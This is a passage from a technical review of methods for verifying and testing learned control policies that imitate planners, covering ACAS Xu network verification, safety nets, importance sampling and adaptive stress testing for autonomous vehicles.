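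They compared the two kinds of training on a simulated robot moving past a round obstacle, in 500 runs of 100 steps each. The behaviour-cloning policy was inside the obstacle at 861 of the 50,000 steps, and the new policy was inside it at 108. Some of these violations were unavoidable because some runs started very close to the obstacle. An optimiser that minimised the same loss directly at each step was inside the obstacle at 185 steps, though less deeply, and took about 650 times as long per decision.

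This is a clear improvement over averaging the left and right answers, but the supporting proof depends on the assumption that some continuous policy is optimal. That assumption fails when an obstacle is straight ahead, because every continuous policy then hits the obstacle from some starting point between those that lead left and those that lead right. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the side as a separate decision.

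### Tests on cars

*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a small model car that follows a path on an indoor track at 0.15 metres per second. It proves that the learned policy is stable without measuring how far the policy is from the planner. The proof requires an energy-like measure of the car's deviation to shrink at every step, whatever the deviation is. During training, a penalty rises steeply as the network approaches the point where the proof would fail. The proof uses a linear model of the car's sideways motion and includes no other road users.

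All six of their policies had such a proof, so the remaining question was how well each one followed the path. The policy closest to the planner's steering differed from it by 1.82 degrees on average and had a typical sideways error of 4.66 centimetres. Another policy differed by 2.31 degrees but had an error of 3.88 centimetres, slightly less than the planner's 4.15. These gaps of under a centimetre don't establish a ranking, but they suggest that once a policy is stable, matching the planner more closely may not improve its driving.

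*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) trains a policy to race a simulated car by alternating between imitating an MPC planner and correcting unsafe actions. For the corrections, a safety filter finds the action closest to the policy's that it can certify as safe, and a block of training steps moves the policy towards that action. The finished policy drives without the filter.

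Policies trained by plain imitation left the track or turned the wrong way in 15.3% of episodes. The new method cut this to 1.0%, or 7 of 720 episodes, with almost the same lap time. All seven came from two of the six training runs. The planner had these violations in 31 of 120 episodes, so a guarantee of staying close to it would have done little to ensure safety. Adding the filter to the planner removed every violation, but a policy trained to imitate this safe combination still had violations in 24 of 360 episodes, because small copying errors used up the margin.

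The theory behind the method guarantees safety only at the training states, and Cao and Borrelli say that racing doesn't meet its conditions. They attribute the improvement to the data, because a safer half-trained policy visits more useful situations, which the planner then labels. A new network trained by plain imitation on data collected this way had violations in only 13 of 360 episodes. The improvement is large, but these tests don't prove how much error the planner can tolerate.

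### Why urban traffic is harder

The systems in these studies have few variables and no other decision-makers. Describing one road user takes at least four numbers, two for position and one each for speed and direction. A scene with 60 road users takes 240, before adding lanes and traffic lights. With that many variables, halving the spacing of the training data would multiply its size by about 10⁷². Whole-trajectory tests avoid this problem because the number of trajectories they need doesn't depend on the number of variables. But they still need a realistic distribution of starting scenes and a simulator in which other road users react believably.

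The movements of other people are also much harder to bound than the behaviour of a reactor. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 6 metres after four seconds. A planner that stayed clear of all those positions could hardly ever drive past an occupied pavement. Engineers therefore have to assume that pedestrians and drivers usually behave reasonably, and the guarantee holds only while they do.

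Cameras add another source of error. The condition on η compares two actions in the same state, but a camera-based policy has to estimate the state first. If a privileged planner brakes for a pedestrian the cameras can't see, the policy's error may be as large as the whole braking command, which no realistic η covers. The method therefore needs a planner restricted to what the policy can see, like LEAD's.

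The large neural networks that some companies use as teachers have no written constraints to tighten, so engineers have no η to compare the student's deviations with.

The method is most usable where engineers know the equations well, as they do for keeping a car on a chosen path at a chosen speed. For that task, they can give the planner a margin in centimetres, convert it into a permitted steering error and test the policy against that limit. A tolerance in degrees of steering doesn't settle decisions such as whether to pull out in front of a cyclist.

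## Can agreement with the planner be proved for every input?

If a planner has few enough inputs, engineers can compare the policy with it in every situation instead of only in a sample. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a system that determines which way an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft. Its planner is a huge table of decisions computed in advance, and researchers have tried to replace the table with small neural networks.

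### A planner stored as a table

Seven numbers describe an encounter in ACAS Xu: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The table covers a grid of 120 million combinations of these numbers. For each combination, it holds a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the highest score.

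The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version 180 times smaller. It still needed over 2 gigabytes, while older aircraft computers could hold about 120 megabytes. They trained networks to reproduce the scores in about 2.4 megabytes. The final design has 45 networks with about 11,000 parameters each. The previous advice and the time to loss of vertical separation determine which network runs.

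An early version, a single large network, gave different advice from the table at only 2.02% of grid points. But the table advises no turn at most of those points, and where it does advise one, networks trained in the same way missed it 6% to 10% of the time. Networks trained with ordinary squared error missed it 26% to 28% of the time. The improvement came from a loss function that penalised errors more heavily when they could change which advice scored highest.

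In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks led to about 1,451 near mid-air collisions and the table to 1,472, which is no real difference. An earlier set of 45 networks led to 1,846. Much of the improvement came from removing a sudden jump in the table's scores before training and adding it back to the networks' output with a formula, because networks approximate jumps poorly.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with newer tables. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57% to 70% of the turns. Part of the disagreement probably comes from a change of planner. The newer tables have about 450 million grid points in total, and the networks seem to have learned from an older, smaller table.

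### Proving things about single outputs

The simplest kind of proof concerns one output at a time. For example, it could show that the network orders a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, at every distance and speed in a stated range. Testing can't establish this, because the range contains infinitely many values.

A verifier can prove agreement for every input because the networks consist of simple units that either pass on a positive number or output zero. With the on-off pattern of the units fixed, the whole network is a linear formula. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, so modern verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, the subject of *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), avoid listing them. They compute limits on the output that hold for a whole region of inputs, and split the problem into smaller pieces when the limits are too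 loose to settle the question.

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) presents a much simpler method, which rounds every input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. In their example, this leaves only 860,672 possible inputs, and one processor core ran their larger network on all of them in 0.87 seconds. A conventional verifier took 171 seconds to check a single property of the same network.

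This also shows whether the network agrees with the table at each grid point. Jia and Rinard's larger network matched the table's advice at 98.54% of points. The other 12,600 or so are all known, so engineers can inspect each of them.

Many planners are optimisation problems with no table to compare against. For a planner with a linear model and a quadratic cost, Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, write the network and the planner into one larger optimisation problem and search for the worst disagreement:

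maximise |policy's action at x − planner's action at x| over all permitted states x

*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) proves that the policy inherits the planner's stability if the maximum difference between their outputs is no larger than the error the planner tolerates. Checking this maximum replaces the sampling that Hertneck and colleagues used for their reactor, and it does not leave 1% unaccounted for.

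But the calculation is very slow. Sosnin and Tsay tried it on a system with four state variables and networks of only 60 neurons, allowing an hour for each network. Their best method finished 73 cases out of 100 when the neurons were arranged in six layers of ten, and 25 when they were all in one layer. They suspect that most of the time is spent on the planner's half of the problem, so a simpler network would not help much.

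### Searching backwards from a collision

A policy can pass every check on its individual outputs and still cause a crash, for example by turning left now and right five seconds later. Ruling this out requires closed-loop verification, in which the proof combines the network with the aircraft's motion over many decisions.

Most tools for this kind of proof work forwards. They start with a set of possible states and calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, plus a few it couldn't, then repeat. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug dosing, explains that this excess builds up from step to step, which limits such tools to short periods.

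Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead worked backwards from every possible near collision, meaning two aircraft less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these near collisions into 1,267,200 small sets and, for each set, calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They then ran the networks on rounded versions of those earlier states and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the near collision.

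They repeated this step for each earlier second. If no earlier states remain, the collision can't happen. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, too far for the system to have switched on, the collision is possible.

The search found collisions in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. Their assumptions all favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

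In the most worrying example, the networks cause a near collision. The aircraft flies at about 125 km/h and an intruder approaches from behind at about 1,200 km/h. Based on the published starting positions, they would pass about 1.3 kilometres apart if both flew straight. After a few seconds, the networks command a right turn and keep the aircraft turning for almost a minute, until it is 77 metres from the intruder.

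Random simulation would probably have missed some of the failures. Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and about one per 21 million when the altitude difference was closing. None of these collisions involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

The same method can prove safety over a smaller range. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, it took 32 minutes to prove that the networks with rounded inputs never allow a collision. The proof doesn't cover the networks whose inputs aren't rounded.

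### Was the table any safer?

Bak and Tran prove that the copy is unsafe, but they did not run the original table in these encounters, so their results don't show that copying caused the collisions. The "original system" that they say also collides is the networks without rounding.

In another of Bak and Tran's examples, a much faster intruder comes into range and the networks immediately command a turn, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. They suggest extending the system's range. A table with the same range might also have failed. Turning back into the intruder's path looks more like a copying error, but confirming this would require a run with the table.

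A network that matches the table everywhere also has the table's faults, and there is independent evidence that the table isn't perfect. Boniol and colleagues tested the newer tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had written for the networks, and four of the ten failed in at least one table. Some of those four had already been verified on a few of the networks. Violating a property doesn't necessarily cause a collision, and the property itself may be badly chosen.

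### Using the network only where it matches

If engineers know every state in which the network is wrong, they can store the right answers for those states in a table and use the network for the rest. This combination is known as a safety net. Before each decision, a small program looks up the current state in the table and returns the stored answer if there is one. Otherwise, it runs the network.

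In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built two safety nets, one for HCAS, which advises horizontal turns, and one for VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both systems are simplified, openly available relatives of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
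| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

For VCAS, the networks are wrong at only 2.23% of points, but those exceptions take up more than 99% of the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would cut the total to about 20 MiB.

They compare these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS X tables, which favors the networks because HCAS and VCAS are far smaller than ACAS X. A fairer comparison is with a plain list that stores one byte of advice for each grid point. That would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either safety net as built, so the networks save no memory at this scale.

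The argument for certification is stronger. The European aviation regulator, EASA, wants developers of learned systems to show how well a network generalises beyond its training data, but statistical bounds on this are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem by training and testing on the whole table. They check every grid point and correct every error, so no error remains on the grid. A worse network would need a longer list of exceptions, but the network and list together would still match the table at every grid point. This argument relies on their reading of EASA's guidance, and EASA has not certified the system.

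The guarantee covers only grid points. Real states fall between them, and the system rounds each one to the nearest point. An earlier safety net, published by Damour and colleagues in 2021, was stricter in this respect. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, a verifier checked the network over whole boxes of continuous states, and any box it couldn't confirm went on the list of exceptions. That version covered 304,000 boxes, with both speeds fixed and no vertical separation.

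HCAS also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of speeds and distances would take about 1.2 billion points for each part of the ACAS Xu table, compared with 53,792 in HCAS.

### Compressing the table without error

Boniol and colleagues question whether a network is needed. They store the table as a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. Suppose a car should brake if there is a vehicle ahead and it is either close or slowing down. A good diagram starts with whether there is a vehicle ahead. If there isn't, no further questions are needed. When two branches would continue the same way, the diagram stores the continuation once and both branches lead to it.

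This suits ACAS Xu because neighbouring states usually have the same advice. Thirty binary digits identify each state, and the order in which the diagram tests them greatly affects its size. For one table, a better order cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

Each of the five tables shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. Some of the reduction comes from dropping the scores and keeping only the winning advice, but even a plain list of advice would need about 90 megabytes per table. The networks are smaller, at 0.5 megabytes per table, but they make mistakes. Boniol and colleagues checked the finished program for each diagram against every entry in its table and found no differences. On a desktop computer, the programs averaged 0.45 microseconds per decision, compared with 1.58 for the networks.

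The diagrams also make it easier to prove single-output properties. Engineers write the property as a second diagram and compute the states where the two conflict. If there are none, the property holds at every grid point. Otherwise, they get an exact counterexample.

The main drawback is that the diagram stores only the winning advice and loses the scores. ACAS Xu combines the scores for each intruder when several are nearby, so the diagram can handle only one intruder. Christensen and colleagues' networks should have the same problem because they also learn only the winning advice. The networks of Julian and colleagues keep the scores, and in one simulation they guided ten aircraft past each other.

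### Why a driving planner is harder to tabulate

The size of a table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a driving planner takes as input the car's own speed and four numbers for each other road user, and the table has 40 values for each input. With one other road user, the table has 40⁵, or about 102 million, entries, close to the size of the ACAS Xu table that Julian and colleagues copied. A planner that takes 175 milliseconds per decision, like the one used by Pulver and colleagues, would fill the table in about 207 days on one computer, or about five hours on a thousand.

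Adding a second road user raises the number of entries to 260 trillion, which would take a million computers almost a year and a half. A busy junction may have 60 road users. The grid would also be coarse, because forty evenly spaced values over 100 metres are 2.5 metres apart, and that distance is more than enough to change whether a gap is safe.

Combining scores for one road user at a time, as ACAS Xu does, would keep the table small but would not preserve the proof. A car may be able to pass either of two cyclists safely and still not fit between them, and a table of scores for single cyclists has no entry for the gap. Cars in dense traffic often lack the room that usually lets aircraft treat intruders separately.

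A table can't be used for camera images, because even a small image has many thousands of pixel values. There is also no precise way to define the set of all images that show a pedestrian, so a verifier has no complete set of images to check.

The size of the policy is another obstacle. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), verifiers that track a system's possible states over time can handle networks with hundreds of neurons, while learned motion planners have millions. When the planner is itself a large network, engineers could in principle use the method in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022), which combines two networks into one that outputs their difference and then calculates bounds on that output. Xiang and Shao demonstrated it on the small ACAS Xu networks, and it is far from being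 able to handle a driving model with billions of parameters.

### Parts of a driving system small enough for proof

Some driving tasks have as few inputs as ACAS Xu or fewer.

| Task | Main inputs | What engineers can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a distance from one car ahead | Gap, closing speed, own speed | Closed-loop safety, given a limit on how hard the car ahead brakes |
| Following a chosen path | Sideways error, heading error, speed, curvature | Closed-loop limits on the error, given a good model of the car |
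| Turning across one oncoming car | Both distances and both speeds | Agreement with the planner at every grid point |
| Choosing a path through dense traffic | 240 or more numbers | Only isolated properties of small networks |
| Driving from camera images | Thousands to millions of pixels | Very little about the whole task |

Distance keeping is the clearest example. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts with a rule that is safe for a drive of any length, then requires the network to obey it. Let p be the gap to the car ahead, v the speed at which it is closing, and B the strongest available braking. The follower can still stop closing in time if

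v² ≤ 2Bp

The network may hold the car's speed for the next tenth of a second only if the car will still have enough room to brake afterwards. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second and the braking limit is 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to brake. With a gap of 12 metres, it will have 11 left after a tenth of a second, so it may hold its speed. With a gap of 10.5 metres, it would have only 9.5 left, so it must brake now.

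The verifier then only has to show that the network obeys the rule for every gap and closing speed, a check with two inputs and one output. The network doesn't have to agree with any planner. But B is braking relative to the car ahead, so it is zero if that car brakes just as hard. Engineers then need a more cautious rule that also accounts for both cars' speeds.

Turning across one oncoming car has four inputs, so a table with 40 values per input has 2.56 million entries. The same planner, at 175 milliseconds per entry, could fill it in about five days. Engineers could then check a network against every entry, but they could also put the table itself in the car. It would take up a few megabytes, and lookups would be fast. Researchers turned to networks for ACAS Xu because old aircraft computers had so little memory, but a modern car has enough for this table. So where engineers can prove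 agreement by checking every case, they may not need a learned policy.

For larger tasks, engineers can verify a small part of the system and leave the rest unproved. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* does this by adding a small tracking controller that keeps the vehicle close to the trajectory the large planner chose. The verifier calculates how far the vehicle can stray from that trajectory, for a range of starting states, and so can check whether it might hit something. On a road, that check would also depend on correct predictions of where other road users will be.

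## How are rare failures found and counted in testing?

Proofs cover only small parts of driving, so engineers depend on tests, mostly in simulation, for dense traffic. They use the tests to find situations in which the policy fails, so that they can fix it, and to estimate how often it would fail in real traffic. These are separate tasks, because a search can turn up a thousand crashes without showing how often the policy would crash on the road, and engineers can't learn what went wrong from a crash rate, even an accurate one.

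### Why plain simulation is slow

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate ordinary traffic, let the policy drive, and count. If the policy fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the standard error after N runs, as a fraction of p, is

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(Np))

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that estimating a small failure probability p with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs. If p is one in a million and ε is 10%, that is 100 million runs, in which the policy would fail about 100 times. At one minute per run, this amounts to 190 years of simulated driving. A thousand computers running at real-time speed would take about ten weeks, and engineers would have to repeat the runs after every change to the policy. Showing only that the failure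 rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, by the rule of three.

### Importance sampling

Nearly all of those 100 million runs are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test than on the road, then counts each crash as less than one crash to compensate. Let P(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. Then, for n runs,

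estimated crash rate = (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all runs that end in a crash

The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the weight of the crash. Suppose another driver cuts in hard in one merge out of 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of those merges and in no others. Its true crash rate is one per million merges. If engineers make the hard cut-in happen in half of their simulated merges, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, they expect 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The estimated crash rate is then 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one per million, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Plain simulation needs 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

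The method is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero wherever the policy might crash. If q(x) is above zero but too small in some of those places, the estimate can still be far off. Suppose the policy also crashes in one in a million merges without a cut-in, perhaps because it misidentifies an oddly shaped lorry, so the true rate is two in a million. The test includes only 10,000 merges without a cut-in, so there is a 99% chance that none of them ends in a crash. The engineers would then report one in a million, give or take 10%, which is half the true rate. In the other 1% of tests, a crash of this kind would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about a hundred in a million.

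A learned policy is especially prone to this problem because it can fail in an easy scene that was missing from its training data and that no engineer would think to test.

### Learning which traffic is dangerous

Real traffic has too many variables for engineers to choose q by hand. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which starts by simulating ordinary traffic, shifts q towards the most dangerous 1% or so of the runs, and repeats with the new q. To get a realistic P, they trained networks to imitate drivers recorded on a Californian motorway, then varied the 404 numbers in the last layer to produce drivers with different habits. Five of these drivers shared two kilometres of road with the policy under test. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they carried on as they were, fell below a threshold.

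One of the two policies tested was trained by imitation learning. The adapted traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary traffic, largely by boxing in the policy's car and making the vehicles behind it start 20% faster.

That is a modest gain, and for the imitation policy it doesn't count the 100 rounds of up to 5,000 runs used in the search. At one threshold, 100,000 weighted runs gave a rate of 0.00108, while 1.3 million plain runs gave 0.00133. The rates differ by about two and a half standard errors, so the adapted traffic may have underrepresented some kinds of danger.

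Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved far larger savings in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Their starting point is that the weight of a whole run is a product over all its time steps:

W = Π P(uₖ | sₖ)/q(uₖ | sₖ)

Here uₖ is what the other drivers do at step k in situation sₖ. If the test alters every step slightly, the weights become very unequal, because 300 ratios of 1.1 multiply to 2.6 trillion and 300 ratios of 0.9 multiply to almost zero. Feng and colleagues therefore have all the simulated drivers behave normally nearly all the time. A selected driver makes a hostile move only at selected moments, with a probability that a neural network has learned, so the ratio is exactly 1 at every other step.

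Rarity also makes that network hard to train, because most steps of most runs contain no danger and the few that do have little influence on what it learns. Dense reinforcement learning drops the harmless steps from the training data and joins the critical ones. In one comparison on a simulated motorway, this removed 99.3% of the steps and the network learned to cause crashes, while an ordinary reinforcement learner trained on all the data made no progress.

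The table shows the number of runs needed to estimate a crash rate to within about 30% at 90% confidence. The test-track figures for ordinary traffic had to be calculated.

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
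| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400-metre motorway, crashes were 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the number of runs needed fell by a factor of only 2,100 because crashes had unequal weights in the estimate. With equal weights, about 30 crashes would have been enough for the same precision, but the 91,000 runs contained about 290. The track results call for more caution than the simulated ones because 156 runs can't include many different kinds of crash.

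Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million plain simulation runs, and its weighted crash rates matched theirs for each type of crash. Training the same network in a more conventional way underestimated the crash rate. Developers who can't do hundreds of millions of plain runs could do a similar check on a deliberately bad policy, which crashes often enough that fewer runs are needed to measure its crash rate.

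### Set exercises and whole trips

Several of the same researchers have since built these methods into an independent assessment for complete automated vehicles. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues propose two tests. One resembles a human driving test, with set exercises such as responding to a cut-in. In the other, the vehicle makes whole trips through simulated traffic that importance sampling has made more dangerous. *Part II* (2026) applies both tests to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The tests treat the vehicle as a black box, so they would work equally well on a policy that imitates a planner, although Autoware doesn't.

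Autoware passed 6 of the 14 exercises, where a single collision meant failure. It collided in 2.6% of the cases with a left turn across oncoming traffic and 79% of those with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. In the whole-trip tests, about 3,500 laps of a simulated town gave an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. At that rate, plain simulation would be enough to count crashes, because 33,000 miles would contain about 100. For a policy as safe as those human drivers, observing that many would take 33 million miles.

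The trips also uncovered faults that the exercises had missed. On one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck if another car edged in at a particular relative position, because trying to plan a new path triggered a software error. Liu and colleagues reported the error and the developers fixed it. Autoware also crashed several times when it had right of way and didn't respond to an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path.

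### Searching for the likeliest failure

If the aim is only to find failures, engineers can drop the weights and search directly. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable crash. Searching for any crash at all would be useless, because a lorry can always swerve into the car at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used the method on prototypes of the ACAS X aircraft system in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

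The search uses a learning algorithm that tries to make the system fail. At each step t, the algorithm chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a manoeuvre by the other pilot, and scores log p(xₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances. At the end of the run, it gains a bonus R if the aircraft nearly collided, and otherwise loses d, the distance by which they missed each other. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among all the runs that end in a near collision, the most likely one has the highest score. Until the search finds a near collision, the penalty d steers it towards closer misses.

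The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Lee and colleagues gave plain random simulation the same computing time, and it found none. With three aircraft, the search found them in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received instructions to climb at the same rate, which did not separate them. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

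*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. It replaced the aircraft study's tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur and used less computation. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a crosswalk while the search controls the pedestrians' accelerations and the noise in the car's sensors.

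### Crashes that the planner avoids

For a policy that copies a planner, the most informative crashes are those the planner would have avoided. Lee and colleagues' differential adaptive stress testing searches for such failures by simulating the system under test and a baseline side by side, and finding disturbances that make only the system under test fail. They tested ACAS X this way, using TCAS, the older system it replaces, as the baseline.

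The same idea applies to a policy and planner that face the same dense merge, from a slip road into slow, closely spaced traffic. The disturbances are the accelerations of the surrounding drivers, their willingness to make room, and the sensor noise. The policy drives in one simulation and the planner in the other. The search maximises

R·[policy crashes] − d₁·[policy does not crash] − R·[planner crashes] + d₂·[planner does not crash] + Σₜ (log p(xₜ) + log p(x′ₜ))

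Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. The distances d₁ and d₂ are how close the policy and the planner come to another vehicle, in metres, while xₜ and x′ₜ are the disturbances in the two simulations. With R = 1,000 and some invented values, three merges might score as follows:

| What happens | Policy | Planner | Sum of logs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver behind closes the gap late | Crashes | Waits, 4 m clear | −40 | 964 |
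| A lorry swerves across two lanes | Crashes | Crashes | −90 | −90 |
| Everyone leaves room | Merges, 2 m clear | Merges, 3 m clear | −20 | −19 |

Both simulations start from the same positions and use the same random numbers, but the other drivers can take different paths in each. This is essential in a merge, where a driver may make room for a car that edges forward but not for one that hesitates.

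A simpler method is to find crashes for the policy alone, replay each one with the planner, and keep those that the planner avoids. Lee and colleagues note that because this method doesn't consider the planner until the search is over, it can spend much of the search on scenes where both systems fail. The joint search takes more computing time per step because it has to run the planner each time. Lee and colleagues ran 3,000 iterations of up to 50 steps for each starting position. With a planner that takes 175 milliseconds per decision, such a search could take about seven hours per merge on one computer.

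The search kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. Of the 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When the search was reversed, 39 paths ended in a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. ACAS X also does better in plain simulation, where it reduces near collisions by 17% to 54% depending on the set of encounters. But 28 in 27,000 is not a failure rate, because the search chose the paths, and all 28 came from 10 starting positions. For a learned policy and the planner it copies, the reversed search would find scenes in which the policy drives better.

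If the planner avoids a crash that the policy had, the crash was avoidable, at least with the planner's information. If the policy doesn't receive that information, the crash may not be due to an error in copying the planner.

Without a suitable baseline, engineers need another way to establish that a crash was avoidable. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) adjust the paths of the other vehicles in a recorded scene until one hits the car under test, using a learned model of traffic to keep the new paths plausible. A further optimisation then looks for a path the car could have taken to avoid the collision. If it can't find one, the scene is no use for improving the planner.

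Even when every generated scene is avoidable, a policy's failure rate depends heavily on how the generator works. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* reports that changing one constant in the generator raised Flow Planner's failure rate from 13% to 42% on the same 64 cases. Diffusion Planner's rate rose only from 8% to 11%.

### Catalogues and coverage

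Engineers use a scenario catalogue to show which situations the tests included, because a list of crashes doesn't show this. The catalogue usually has three levels of detail (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the car merges into dense traffic". A logical scenario adds ranges, for example gaps of 5 to 30 metres and speeds of 10 to 40 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

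Coverage is the share of the catalogue, or of the possible combinations, that the tests include. Ten parameters with five values each have 9.8 million combinations. Testers can instead include every pair of values at least once, which takes only a few dozen tests. Those tests may miss a crash that requires three conditions at once.

A catalogue can also include every type of scenario but test each one too few times. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) breaks down Bench2Drive results by type of scenario, but each type has only five routes. A policy that completes all five could still have a failure rate as high as 45% on that type, at 95% confidence. The breakdown is still useful because it shows that merging into slow traffic is among the easier types for most planners, while parking exits and junctions without traffic lights remain hard. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*,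 PDM-Lite and three other systems scored 100 on parking exits, while another three scored below 2.

Liu and colleagues chose their 14 exercises to represent types of crash that make up 63.3% of those reported in one Michigan county. This is a sensible way to choose, but passing the exercises doesn't show that a vehicle would avoid all such crashes, since each type has endless variations. They also graded the cases within each exercise by difficulty. For cut-ins, they took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each possible case. They then tested most densely where the necessary braking was harder than in 99% of the human examples, and left out cases harder than any the human drivers had handled.

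Hodge and colleagues use language models to look for gaps in a scenario catalogue. One model generates new scenarios from a description of the system and its surroundings, a second model critiques them, and the simulation results guide the next batch. This could help when nobody knows which parameters to vary.

Failures may remain even after a search stops finding new ones. When Lee and colleagues' search ended without a near collision, they couldn't tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed something. The search kept finding more near collisions as they gave it more computing time. One way to judge a search is to plant known faults in a policy and count how many it finds. It is better to use several policies, since a method may expose one policy's weaknesses but not another's. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares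 four methods on six policies, three of them learned.

### How far to trust the simulator

Extra runs reduce the sampling error but not errors in P, the model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the policy in the merging example crashes twice in a million merges instead of once, and no number of simulated runs would reveal it. Once engineers find such an error in road data, importance sampling makes it easy to correct. In this example, they only have to double the weight of each crash, from 0.0002 to 0.0004, and can reuse the same 20,000 runs.

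Finding failures requires less realism than counting them. Hodge and colleagues cite evidence that even crude simulation can expose faults in a robot's navigation. Engineers can often reproduce a particular crash on a test track, but they can't check a failure rate of one in a million that way.

Liu and colleagues offer a good check on simulated human traffic. Their simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data, and the mix of crash types is similar. However, they had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times. Crash statistics also don't show how people behave around an automated car. In a dense merge, the result depends on how often drivers make room for the car being tested, so engineers would need to compare the simulation with logs from supervised test drives.

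The other main gap is perception error. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of the other vehicles, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors. Such a test would miss many of the possible failures of a policy that drives from camera images. O'Kelly and colleagues rendered images for their camera policy, but those simulations ran about 15 times slower.

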